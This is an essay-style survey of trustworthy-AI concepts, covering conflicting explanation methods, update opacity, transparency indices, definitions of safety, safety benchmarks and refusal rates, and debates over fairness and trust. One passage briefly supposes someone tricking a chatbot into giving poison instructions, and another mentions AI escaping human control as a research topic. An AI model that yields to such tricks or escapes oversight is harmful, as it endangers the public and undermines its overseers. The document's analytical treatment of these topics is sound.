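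One test used a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk labels from seven facts about each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of explanation methods, the two rankings of those facts by importance were negatively correlated for several defendants, so facts that ranked high under one method tended to rank low under the other. On a model that sorted news by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the eleven most important words in the same position. The results for images depended on whether the methods scored patches or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about larger patches, with a rank correlation of about 0.90, but two gradient methods, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

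Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such disagreements between explanations. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also asked people how they resolved disagreements. In 86% of the answers, people either gave an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know. The models were small by current standards, but disagreement was about as strong for the neural networks as for simpler models, or stronger, so there is little reason to expect that it has disappeared in larger models.

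Disagreement doesn't prove that any of the methods is wrong. Suppose the ranking tool were simple enough to write down:

$$\text{score} = 2 \times \text{years of experience} + 5 \times \text{sales certificates}$$

Applicants need 27 points for an interview. Maria has ten years and one certificate, so she scores 25 and doesn't get an interview. Tom has fourteen years and no certificate, so he scores 28 and gets one. The following three explanations of Maria's score each correspond to one of the gradient methods.

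| Question | Experience | Certificates | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much would one more add to her score? | +2 | +5 | gradient |
| How many of her 25 points came from this? | +20 | +5 | gradient × input |
| Why did she score three points less than Tom? | −8 | +5 | integrated gradients, with Tom as the reference |

Every figure is correct, but certificates matter most in answer to the first question, experience matters most in answer to the second, and experience counts against her in the comparison with Tom. There are also two true answers to what would have got her an interview, one more year of experience or one more certificate.

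So faithfulness rules out some explanations, such as one based on Maria's typing speed, but the choice among the rest depends on the explanation's purpose. If Maria plans to apply again, she should ask what would raise her score. An auditor who wants to know what the scores consist of should ask where the points came from. The pragmatists are right that the audience determines the question, but the model still determines the answer, as their opponents rightly say. Páez's willingness to accept approximations is riskier, because an approximation that is good enough for Maria to plan her next application may leave out what she would want to contest.

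Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, argue that methods have such choices built into them, often without users noticing. They examine four methods that all trace gradients backwards through a network to highlight parts of an image:

- Plain gradients assume that a complete explanation exists and that we can calculate it from the model.
- Grad-CAM also assumes that an explanation exists, but its developers justified it by how well the highlights locate the object in the picture.
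- Layer-wise relevance propagation defines an explanation as a set of contributions that add up approximately to the output. Its developers supported it mainly with visual evidence.
- Integrated gradients explains an input only in relation to a reference input.

Mattioli and colleagues conclude that small technical changes can alter what counts as an explanation, and that validating one method by another's standards may be meaningless. They analyse how the methods' original papers justified them, so their work doesn't measure how often the methods disagree, and they accept that later work may justify a method differently. Their label for integrated gradients, "postmodern", also seems overdone, because a comparison between two people can still be a plain fact, such as that Maria got eight points fewer than Tom for experience.

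Transparency involves a trade-off between how complete an explanation is and how easily people can understand it. The full model and all its training data might explain a decision completely, but nobody could understand them all. Any explanation that people can follow leaves something out, and a vendor can exploit this by choosing explanations that make an unfair model look fair.

With a real neural network, it is much harder to tell a harmless disagreement from an error. Krishna and colleagues note that the true importance of each feature is usually unknown. One way to test an explanation is to retrain the model without the features the explanation picks out, but a buyer often has no access to the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. Reducing disagreement could spare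 users some confusion, but two methods can agree on a wrong answer.

### When a familiar system changes

People can also lose their understanding of a system after an update. Ferrario and Hatherley discuss *update opacity*, which occurs when expert users can't say why a new version of a model gives a different output from the old version for the same input. The information they need may not exist, may be somewhere they can't reach in time, or may be too technical for them to use.

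Their main example is an imaginary system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. The doctors have no time to study the model, so they rely on what they have learned from eight months of using it. Then the hospitals' scanners get new firmware, and the provider retrains the model on recent scans. Overall performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients. A doctor who had learned when to trust that recommendation no longer knows when to trust it, although the interface looks the same as before.

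Announcing every update would bury the important ones, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule. The provider keeps a list of measurements of the system, *m*, covering matters such as accuracy and robustness. It must tell users about an update at time *t*<sub>i</sub> if

$$\Delta\big(m(t_0),\, m(t_i)\big) > \varepsilon$$

where *t*<sub>0</sub> is the time of deployment, Δ is a measure of distance, and ε is a threshold chosen for that use. Doctors would see a short notice on the screen they already work with, and auditors would get a fuller record.

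Comparing each version with the original is sensible because it catches small changes that add up. Suppose the ranking tool passes 30% of career changers, each update lowers that by two percentage points, and ε is five points. A comparison with the previous version would never trigger a notice, but a comparison with the original would trigger one at the third update, when the rate has fallen by six points. However, if a later update restored the 30%, the distance from the original would return to zero and the rule would require no notice, even though recruiters had by then got used to the lower rate.

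The rule can also detect only changes in what the provider measures. In the stroke example, if the provider listed only overall performance, the list would hardly change, and the doctors would hear nothing about elderly patients. Ferrario and Hatherley allow for measurements of subgroups, but somebody has to identify the right subgroup before the update.

### What a transparency index counts

Some researchers measure the transparency of the companies that build models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no indicators, worth one point each. 34 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources behind a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time before they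 discussed their differences, so the indicators are fairly exact. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) defines transparency as public access to information, and openness as public access to at least the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Releasing the weights earns one point. In the index's summary, DeepSeek and Alibaba score 32 and 26 although anyone can download their models, while the company Writer, which kept its weights closed, scores 72.

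Equal weights make the total easy to calculate but hard to interpret. A company gets one point for publishing an organisation chart and one for disclosing the size of its training data, though an auditor of the ranking tool would be unlikely to value the two equally. A developer can also earn some of the points by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that has it. It gets another point for showing users the reasoning a model writes before its answer, although this text can be readable without fully explaining how the model reached the answer.

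The average fell from 58 in 2024, but the comparison is unreliable because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same. Individual disclosures are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing provider, but neither did so in 2025. Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into the exercise. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those whose information the researchers had to find, partly because the reports included new information.

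None of the 100 indicators measures whether people can get an explanation of a decision about them or know that AI was involved. This is reasonable for an index of developers, since IBM doesn't control what an employer does with its model. But if the ranking tool ran on IBM's model, Maria couldn't learn from IBM's score of 95 why she missed the interview.

Counting only public information also leaves out what companies tell regulators and evaluators in confidence. A developer's score could therefore fall in a year when regulators learned more about its models. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure, which it argues can't by itself create the trust and accountability that public transparency makes possible.

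## What counts as a safe system?

Engineers use the word "safe" in at least three ways. They may mean that a system causes no harm, that its risk of harm is acceptably low, or that somebody has its dangers under control. A buyer can therefore know exactly how a system works and still not know whether to call it safe.

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers health questions. In one year, 100,000 people ask it whether they can skip breakfast if they aren't hungry, and it says yes every time. For most adults this answer is harmless. But 1,000 of the people who ask take insulin, and 20 of those inject their usual morning dose, eat nothing and end up in hospital with dangerously low blood sugar.

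If safety means the absence of harm, the chatbot was unsafe that year. If it means acceptably low risk, whether the chatbot was safe depends on whose risk we consider, since 1 in 5,000 people who asked went to hospital, but 1 in 50 of those on insulin did. If it means control of hazards, the chatbot would have been unsafe even in a year when nobody fell ill, because nothing stopped it from giving that answer to people on insulin.

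### No harm, or not much risk?

In her slides *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, MIT engineer Nancy Leveson gives a strict definition of safety as the absence of losses. This makes sense as a goal, but hardly any system would pass it as a test. It would also count a dangerous chatbot as safe if, by luck, nobody had been hurt yet.

The definition still leaves open what counts as a loss. Leveson's examples include death, injury, pollution, damage to a company's reputation and a delayed product launch. By that list, a company that holds back a dangerous chatbot for a month suffers a loss. A narrower list could exclude delayed launches, but someone would still have to decide whether insults, leaked medical records and bad advice that nobody follows count as losses.

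Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people often use the comparative "safer", and took this as evidence that "safe" does not have an all-or-nothing meaning. The evidence is suggestive at best, since people also say that one glass is emptier than another, even though "empty" can have an all-or-nothing meaning.

Risk analysts usually measure risk as expected harm. They list the possible harmful events, multiply the probability *p* of each by its severity *s*, and add up the results:

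$$R = \sum_i p_i \, s_i$$

One chatbot might put ten people in hospital every year. Another might have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an error that puts 100,000 people in hospital, and otherwise harm nobody. Both have an expected harm of ten hospital admissions a year, yet a health minister could reasonably consider the second less safe. Calculating expected harm also requires a single scale of severity, and it isn't obvious how many broken legs are as bad as a death.

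People who agree on a figure for *R* can still disagree about how low it needs to be. A Gresham College lecture calls "how safe is safe enough" a social question rather than a scientific or engineering one. Suppose the pharmacy could prevent all 20 hospital admissions by paying a pharmacist £2 per answer to check all 100,000. That would cost £10,000 for each admission avoided, and further testing of the chatbot wouldn't show whether the money was well spent.

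An acceptable risk isn't always a safe one. A dying patient may sensibly accept an experimental drug that nobody would call safe, because the possible benefit is so large. Similarly, a company that argues that its chatbot helps far more people than it harms has given a reason to accept the risk, but it hasn't shown that the chatbot is safe.

### Why low risk may not be enough

In *Safety is more than the antonym of risk* (2006), Möller, Hansson and Peterson argued that safety also depends on how much we know. Suppose an old chatbot has given 100 dangerous answers in a million conversations, and a new one has given a single dangerous answer in 20,000 conversations. The new one has a lower estimated rate, 1 in 20,000 compared with 1 in 10,000, but the estimate is less certain because it is based on fewer conversations. With a standard 95% confidence interval, the true rate could be as high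 as about 1 in 3,600 for the new chatbot and about 1 in 8,200 for the old one, so a cautious hospital might choose the old one.

Möller (2005) concludes in *Analysing Safety* that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate, and that the best substitute is an intersubjective one. On this view, a verdict of "safe" may have to change when people learn something new, even if the system stays the same.

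Engineers' habits support this view. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, recalls that the *Titanic* had sixteen watertight compartments, and that four could flood without danger. People therefore believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. He then imagines a new ship that seems unsinkable, where lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved. He thinks a good engineer should include them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong.

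Suppose the engineers put the ship's chance of sinking at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they made a serious mistake, and the ship would then have a 1 in 10,000 chance of sinking, that possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times their original figure.

A defender of the simpler view could say that this arithmetic only replaces a bad estimate of risk with a better one, so safety is low risk after all. Hansson would answer that the 1 in 1,000 is made up, because nobody can put a meaningful probability on an unknown error in their own calculation, or on people's reactions to a new design. (Drivers with better brakes, for example, sometimes brake later.) A harder objection to answer is that engineers may add lifeboats because they care a great deal about safety and know that they make mistakes, which doesn't show that uncertainty is part of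 what "safe" means. Möller's thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006) holds that we can't fully explain such engineering principles if safety is only the reduction of risk. Whoever is right about the meaning, an assessor has good reason to ask how much evidence supports a low failure rate.

### Controlling hazards, and where the system ends

Leveson's *Safety-III* defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable, and aims to achieve it by controlling hazards, which are system states that can lead to such losses. Giving a patient the wrong medicine is a hazard even though it often does no harm, and the breakfast answer is a hazard for the same reason. Leveson wants designers to ask why the system allows a hazard and to change the system, without waiting for enough accidents to estimate a probability. She also warns that years without accidents make people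 overconfident, since the risk may not have changed.

Leveson's best-known example separates safety from reliability. Someone who fires a reliable gun in an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, is using it safely. In a crowded shopping mall, the same gun is just as reliable but extremely dangerous. Leveson concludes that safety, unlike reliability, depends on context. Reliability can depend on context too, since a gun that always fires in dry air might jam in the rain. But her example shows that a system can do exactly what its makers specified and still be unsafe because of who is nearby.

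For Leveson, the system includes people, procedures and organisations as well as machines. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies her work to AI and argues that design choices about the model alone can't make an AI system safe. Without changing its model, the pharmacy could have the website ask about medication first and send everyone on insulin to a pharmacist. The model would still give the same answer about breakfast, but that answer would no longer reach the people it could hurt.

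This approach still requires judgements about what to accept. The definition includes the word "unacceptable", and somebody has to choose which stakeholders' opinions count. A pharmacy with money for only one improvement also has to decide which hazard to control first, which seems hard to do without some idea of probability.

Including more in the system makes it harder to say where the designer's responsibility stops. Hansson gives the example of a bridge. Everyone expects its designer to make sure that it doesn't collapse. But people also dive from bridges, throw things at the boats below and commit crimes in dark corners underneath. The designer can often prevent such things more easily than anyone can later, which is a reason to include them, but no designer can foresee every use.

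### Amazon, the ACLU and the wrong faces

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2020) describes a dispute about whether a facial recognition system was safe. Amazon's Rekognition service lets customers search collections of images for matching faces. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, built a database of arrest photographs and used Rekognition to search it for members of the US Congress. The software wrongly matched some members with people who had been arrested, and a disproportionate 40% of the wrongly matched members were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that Rekognition was unsafe for uses such as policing.

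Amazon replied that the ACLU had used Rekognition wrongly. The software reports a match when its confidence is above a threshold that the customer can set, and the ACLU had set it lower than Amazon recommended for such a risky task.

Amazon and the ACLU could accept every figure in the test and still disagree, because Amazon was judging software that customers use as instructed, while the ACLU was judging what could happen once a police force had it. If the system includes the officer who chooses the threshold, then a setting that allows a bad choice is an uncontrolled hazard. Amazon could remove that hazard by fixing a high threshold for police customers, but the software would then miss more genuine matches, and somebody would have to decide how many missed suspects to accept to avoid one false accusation.

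Dobbe and colleagues treat the dispute as a case of vagueness, but vagueness in the philosophers' narrower sense explains little of it, because the two sides weren't disagreeing about a borderline case. Their own analysis points to deeper differences. They read the ACLU's position as resting on the idea that misidentifying people and correcting the mistake later is unacceptable. They also ask whether cities should adapt to facial recognition or the software should adapt to cities, and they cite a critic who thinks such tools should hardly ever be used and would still object if the threshold were more accurate.

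Dobbe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. People settle such "hard choices" by committing to one option. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want the people a system affects to be able to object while developers design, train and deploy it. This could make the choice of a threshold more legitimate, but it wouldn't make the meaning of "safe" more exact.

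### What the field of AI safety covers

The harms that assessors look for also depend on what they think AI safety covers. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broad definition includes research on biased hiring tools as well as research on AI that might help terrorists or escape human control. It excludes some work, such as research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on transparency as something valuable in itself.

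Many researchers say they accept something like this definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find two trends that narrow it in practice. One is to reserve the term "AI safety" for catastrophic risks from future systems. The other is to treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude work that doesn't use engineers' methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

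They ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have, and judge each candidate by two purposes. It should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and using it should help reduce harm.

On the first purpose, they point out that much central work, such as research on how models process information, isn't specifically about catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text, so a concept that puts these two problems in different fields hides their common cause.

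For the second purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses projects and experts to consult only by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. The second does the same but considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. They argue that the two restricted communities will prevent less harm because they exclude some good projects from the start. They add that ideas are easier to test on existing systems, and that companies could use talk of distant catastrophes to resist regulation now.

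They consider the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophic risks. Their reply is that such work would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, a community that judges projects on their merits will still favour it. (They suspect that it doesn't.)

This reply assumes that a broad field would judge projects on their merits, which a definition can't guarantee. If results on present systems are easier to assess, as its proponents say, reviewers and funders may favour that work, and research on unprecedented disasters may get less support even where it matters more. A separate field can protect such research. Cancer researchers can specialise without denying that heart disease kills people, and few people think medicine would improve if they had to compete with cardiologists for every grant and conference slot. The comparison of three communities also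 leaves out researchers elsewhere who would keep studying bias and privacy if "AI safety" meant only catastrophe.

The case for the broad concept is stronger where the label gives people influence. When a government asks "AI safety experts" for advice, a narrow definition can exclude people who study discrimination. Giving a specialised field a more specific name, such as "catastrophic AI risk", would avoid much of this problem, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline under any name.

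In 2025, by contrast, the British and US governments narrowed the focus of their AI safety institutes. In February, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Department of Commerce turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Security overlaps with safety but is a different property, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a government institute that tested a model also checked it for bias.

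### What safety benchmarks test

Most people who want to know whether a language model is safe look at its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, using a broad definition of AI safety like Harding and Kirk-Giannini's. It found that 170 of them (81%) test only for risks defined in advance. Another 33 test for new forms of known risks, and just two test for risks that nobody had anticipated.

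In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass-or-fail rate, so a rude joke and instructions for making a poison can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for their levels. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the exact counts as indicative, but the imbalance is too large for a few coding errors to explain.

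The review also found that 143 benchmarks test single, isolated exchanges. Such a test would probably miss the breakfast answer, which contains nothing objectionable and is dangerous only to some people who receive it. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about hate speech, where it matters who is speaking and to whom.

To show what pass rates conceal, they multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Here are the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024:

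| Type of request | Refusal rate | Requests per million | Not refused per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 7,900 | about 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 59,300 | about 11,500 |

(The table in the paper's main text swaps the refusal rates and results for the last two rows. These figures follow its appendix and fit the formula.)

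The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are only about four percentage points apart, but the model lets through nearly ten times as many sexual requests because people make them more often. Which category is most dangerous also depends on how bad each answer is, which the table doesn't measure. Self-harm becomes a larger problem than sexual content if one bad answer about self-harm is more than about 1,050 times as bad as one sexual answer. Also, not every answer in the last column is harmful. An adult may have asked for a love scene in a novel, and a flat refusal may be the wrong response to somebody who is thinking about self-harm.

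Yu and colleagues also built a trial benchmark on the mental health of American teenagers. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the required standard in 12.5% of cases. But many more teenagers use ChatGPT, so the estimated total burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published figures also imply that the average burden per interaction was roughly 50% higher for Claude Sonnet 5. These are rough estimates that rest on assumptions about how often teenagers use each product, and they don't count actual injuries. A parent choosing a chatbot should care about the burden per interaction and could fairly call Claude Sonnet 5 less safe, while a health ministry deciding which company to call first should care about the total and could fairly say the same of GPT-5.6 Sol.

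### Do clear cases make the vagueness harmless?

People don't need a definition of "safe" to know that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a teenager's suicidal thoughts or explain how to make nerve gas. A company can withdraw a system that does such things, and a regulator can ban it, without settling whether a 1 in 5,000 risk of a hospital visit is acceptable. Borderline cases of "safe" matter little for decisions like these.

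But agreement about clear dangers covers fewer cases than it seems to. Some dangers, like that of the breakfast answer, are clear only to somebody who knows the context. Others become clear only after an accident. Most benchmarks test for risks that somebody listed in advance, so a good score is little evidence that a system is free of dangers that nobody foresaw.

People can also agree that two things are dangerous but disagree about which to deal with first. A team with a month to work on the model in the table has to choose between fixing its rare answers about self-harm and its common ones about violence, and to choose well it has to weigh one against the other.

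The hardest task is certifying that a system is safe. After developers have removed the dangers that everyone recognises, assessors still have to judge the remaining risks. They can reject a system for doing something on a list of clear dangers, but a system that does nothing on the list may still be unsafe, because the list may be incomplete.

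## Where does one property end and the next begin?

When the pharmacy's chatbot tells people on insulin that they can skip breakfast, an assessor could record a safety failure, because some of them end up in hospital. The assessor could also record a fairness failure, because the advice serves one group of patients badly, or a transparency failure, because nobody warned customers that the chatbot ignores their medication. The word "overlap", which people often use for such properties, covers at least four relations.

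| Relation | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared meaning | Two words mean the same thing, at least in part | "Explainable" and "interpretable", as some people use them |
| Part and whole | One property includes the other | Security, where a framework lists it under safety |
| Evidence | One property gives a reason to expect the other | A tool's steady results in varied tests, as a sign that it will be safe in use |
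| Correlation | Two properties have tended to occur together so far | Good documentation and good security, if large companies pay for both |

A correlation between two properties doesn't show that improving one will improve the other. If well-documented tools have fewer security faults only because rich companies make them, a small vendor won't make its tool more secure by writing a better manual.

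One way to tell these relations apart is to try to describe a system that has one property but not the other. NIST, for example, describes systems that are highly secure but unfair, or accurate but opaque. If no such description makes sense, the two words share a meaning or one property includes the other.

Properties can also conflict. According to *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025), fairness often suffers when developers improve robustness or explainability, though researchers have studied such interactions too little. In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) explain these conflicts as incompatible demands about what should stay the same when something else changes. Suppose unbroken employment predicts sales success equally well in every town. A hiring tool that relies on it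 will perform consistently across towns, but will give women lower scores. Binkyte and colleagues argue that developers can soften such conflicts by modelling what causes what. Such a conflict concerns how to build a system, and doesn't show that "fair" and "robust" have contradictory meanings.

### Four pairs that people often merge

**Robustness and safety** are separate properties, although robustness can be evidence of safety. A chatbot that gives the same unsafe answer about breakfast however customers word the question is robust but not safe. One that sends customers to a pharmacist whenever they use an unusual phrase isn't robustly useful, but it may be quite safe. Robustness is part of safety only when the stable behavior is a safeguard, such as always asking customers about medication.

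**Accuracy by group and fairness** can be measured by the same number but mean different things. *Pushing the Accuracy-Group Robustness Frontier with Introspective Self-play* (2023) measures robustness by a model's accuracy for the group it serves worst, and notes that this corresponds to "minimax fairness", which is based on how well a system's worst-off group does. Suppose one melanoma detector is 90% accurate for people with light skin and 70% accurate for people with dark skin, while another is 70% accurate for both. Both have a worst-group accuracy of 70%. The second has no gap between groups, but it is no more accurate than the first for either group. Pu and colleagues hold that neither high overall accuracy nor equal figures across groups is enough to establish fairness.

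**Transparency and accountability** often appear together because the same tools serve both. The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) pairs them because its method for understanding an AI system's behaviour fits both equally well, though accountability was most of the motivation. But a vendor could have one without the other. It could publish everything about its tool and refuse to correct any mistake, or keep its code secret and compensate everyone the tool harms. Transparency gives people evidence for holding a vendor to account, but somebody must also have the power to make the vendor respond.

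**Safety and security** are the hardest pair to separate, because experts disagree about where the line falls. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attacks. In its example, Alice sends Bob a message. If she adds a checksum, a short code calculated from the message, Bob can detect accidental damage. But an attacker, Eve, can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. For Bob to detect that too, the code must depend on a secret key.

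Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety from security mainly by what needs protection. Safety protects the outside world from the system, while security protects the system from malicious people. Suppose somebody tricks the chatbot into explaining how to make a poison, then poisons someone with it. By the test of intent, the whole episode belongs to security. By the test of what needs protection, the broken safeguard is a security failure and the poisoning is a safety failure. The test of intent also has borderline cases, such as users who try to provoke a chatbot out of curiosity or for fun.

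The distinction affects how assessors should test. Qi and colleagues note that a fault that occurs by accident one time in a million might occur every time for an attacker who knows how to trigger it. A test on 10,000 ordinary conversations would probably miss the fault.

### One failure, three totals

Suppose tool A misreads the unusual layout that a common screen reader produces, and therefore ranks many blind applicants too low. This is a failure of robustness, because a change of layout causes errors, and of fairness, because blind applicants lose interviews. An assessor starts each of four properties at 90 points and deducts 20 for this failure. Tool B reads every layout but never gives applicants a reason, so the assessor deducts 30 points for transparency.

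| | Robustness | Fairness | Transparency | Safety | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tool A, failure counted twice | 70 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Tool A, failure counted once | 70 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Tool A, failure missed | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Tool B | 90 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 82.5 |

Tool A ranks second if the assessor counts its failure twice and first if it is counted once. It scores best if neither the robustness testers nor the fairness testers count the failure. This could happen if the robustness testers treat it as a fairness problem because it affects disabled people, while the fairness testers treat it as a robustness problem because it looks like a formatting fault.

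Counting a failure twice can be acceptable if the assessor thinks that a fault that makes a tool both erratic and unfair deserves a double penalty. But the assessor should choose this deliberately, and here it would depend only on how somebody had divided the headings. Double counting also does no harm if a tool must pass every heading, since failing two is no worse than failing one, but no scoring rule can make up for a failure that nobody recorded.

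Qi and colleagues describe how such a gap could arise in law. Researchers might call for "AI safety" rules, assuming these will cover attacks. Policymakers who are used to separating safety from security could then write rules that cover only accidents. A narrow definition needn't leave a gap if everyone knows what it excludes. For instance, the US National Science Foundation explicitly excluded defence against adversaries from a research programme on safe learning systems, while the defence research agency DARPA funded work on such defences. An assessor can guard against both mistakes by listing every failure once before marking which properties each one affects.

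### Fairness without solidarity

Brusseau (2021), in *Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics*, separates fairness from solidarity by looking for unusual cases in which they require different things. He follows Aristotle in defining fairness as treating equals equally and unequals unequally, in proportion to their differences. Solidarity means leaving nobody behind, so the most help goes to those who have least.

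In an ordinary case, fairness and solidarity lead to the same action. A Danish company built software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, and there was a risk that it would work less well for callers who weren't native speakers of Danish. Fairness requires the company to improve it for them because a caller's native language has nothing to do with whether the patient is in cardiac arrest. Solidarity requires the same improvement because these callers are the ones left behind. Two engineers could work on it together without noticing that they had different reasons.

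Brusseau considers an unusual case, software that checks skin for cancer. The software works better on light skin, but light-skinned people get skin cancer more often. He argues that fairness permits this gap in performance because people at unequal risk receive unequal protection, while solidarity requires developers to close it. The choice between fairness and solidarity affects whether developers should collect photographs of each skin type in proportion to its cancer risk or equal numbers for all six standard types.

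A single case like this is enough to show that two principles differ, however often they agree. But whether the software is fair depends on whom we count as equals. Brusseau compares groups by their risk of cancer. If we compare people who already have a melanoma, a dark-skinned patient and a light-skinned patient are in equal danger, and fairness requires the software to detect both cancers equally well. His method separates the principles as he defines them, but it can't show that his definition of fairness is the right one.

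The same problem affects his account of COMPAS. He concludes that Northpointe and ProPublica weren't really debating, because Northpointe stood for fairness and ProPublica for solidarity, and their reasons had no common ground. But the principle of treating like cases alike supports both their criteria.

### What does 67% overlap measure?

In the 2024 workshop paper *Representation of Trustworthiness Components in AI Systems*, Manziuk, Barmak and colleagues tried to quantify the overlap among eleven components of trustworthiness, including transparency, privacy and robustness. They reported an average overlap of about 67%.

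They get such figures by collecting published definitions of two components and splitting each into elements. They then estimate what share of the first definition the second also covers, repeat this for other pairs and average the results. Their worked example divides transparency into explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. They judge that the first three directly involve conveying information to users, as explainability does, and so put the overlap between transparency and explainability at 75%.

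Another reader could get a different figure from the same definitions. Manziuk and colleagues say that disclosure also aims to convey information, which would make the overlap 100%. Only one of the four elements is explainability itself, and counting only that one would make the overlap 25%. Rewording the definition could also change the figure. If it had listed disclosure of data, of code and of limitations separately, three of six elements would match, and the overlap would fall to 50% even though "transparency" meant the same thing.

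The figure therefore measures the researchers' judgement of how definitions are worded, which is only a rough guide to how much their meanings overlap. It also mixes different kinds of relation. Manziuk and colleagues treat reliability as overlapping with trust because it is a basis for trust, but a basis for something isn't part of its meaning, just as a good salary record is a basis for a loan but not part of the loan.

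Eleven components make 55 pairs. The paper discusses seven of these pairs, and several combine obviously related components, such as resilience and robustness. If the average rests mainly on pairs like these, it probably overstates the overlap across the whole list. Manziuk and colleagues acknowledge that their method is partly subjective and call the results indicative. A more direct test would be to give several assessors the same set of real failures and count how often they assign one failure to two components.

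### What holds the list together?

Even if assessors could separate every property, they might still wonder why these properties belong on one list. In *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, Reinhardt (2022) examined roughly 100 sets of guidelines and found no principle that all of them linked to trustworthiness. Some included economic growth or women's economic empowerment. She argues that "trustworthiness" is becoming an umbrella term for everything people consider good, and that the guidelines rarely discuss conflicts between its parts, such as the one between transparency and privacy.

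The word "trustworthiness" can still have a meaning if its parts share no common principle. A roadworthy car needs good brakes, lights and tyres, which have little in common except that a car needs them to be fit for the road. Similarly, a purpose could unite the parts of trustworthiness, such as making it reasonable to rely on a system for a particular job. But that purpose would exclude some of what Reinhardt found, such as economic growth, because a recruiter can reasonably rely on a ranking tool that does nothing to promote it.

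*A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) suggests that a system's trustworthiness consists of capabilities that its designers typically specify, such as keeping the false positive rate below 7.5% in every demographic group. This makes the list of capabilities definite and lets it vary from one system to another. However, if a vendor left fairness out of its specification, its tool might count as trustworthy while being unfair, unless someone else could insist that fairness be included.

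### Is "trustworthy AI" nonsense?

When the EU expert group's guidelines appeared, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, made a more radical criticism. He called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces part of his article.

Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces this objection to the distinction between trust and reliance. A friend you trust can betray you by revealing a secret, but a lamp you rely on can only disappoint you by failing. Some critics therefore prefer the term "reliable AI". Freiman expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to survive, but warns that calling a system trustworthy may lead people to hold it responsible for harm when they should blame the people behind it.

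Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, set out the objection as an argument:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill, or keeps its moral obligations to whoever trusts it.
2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems can't be trustworthy.

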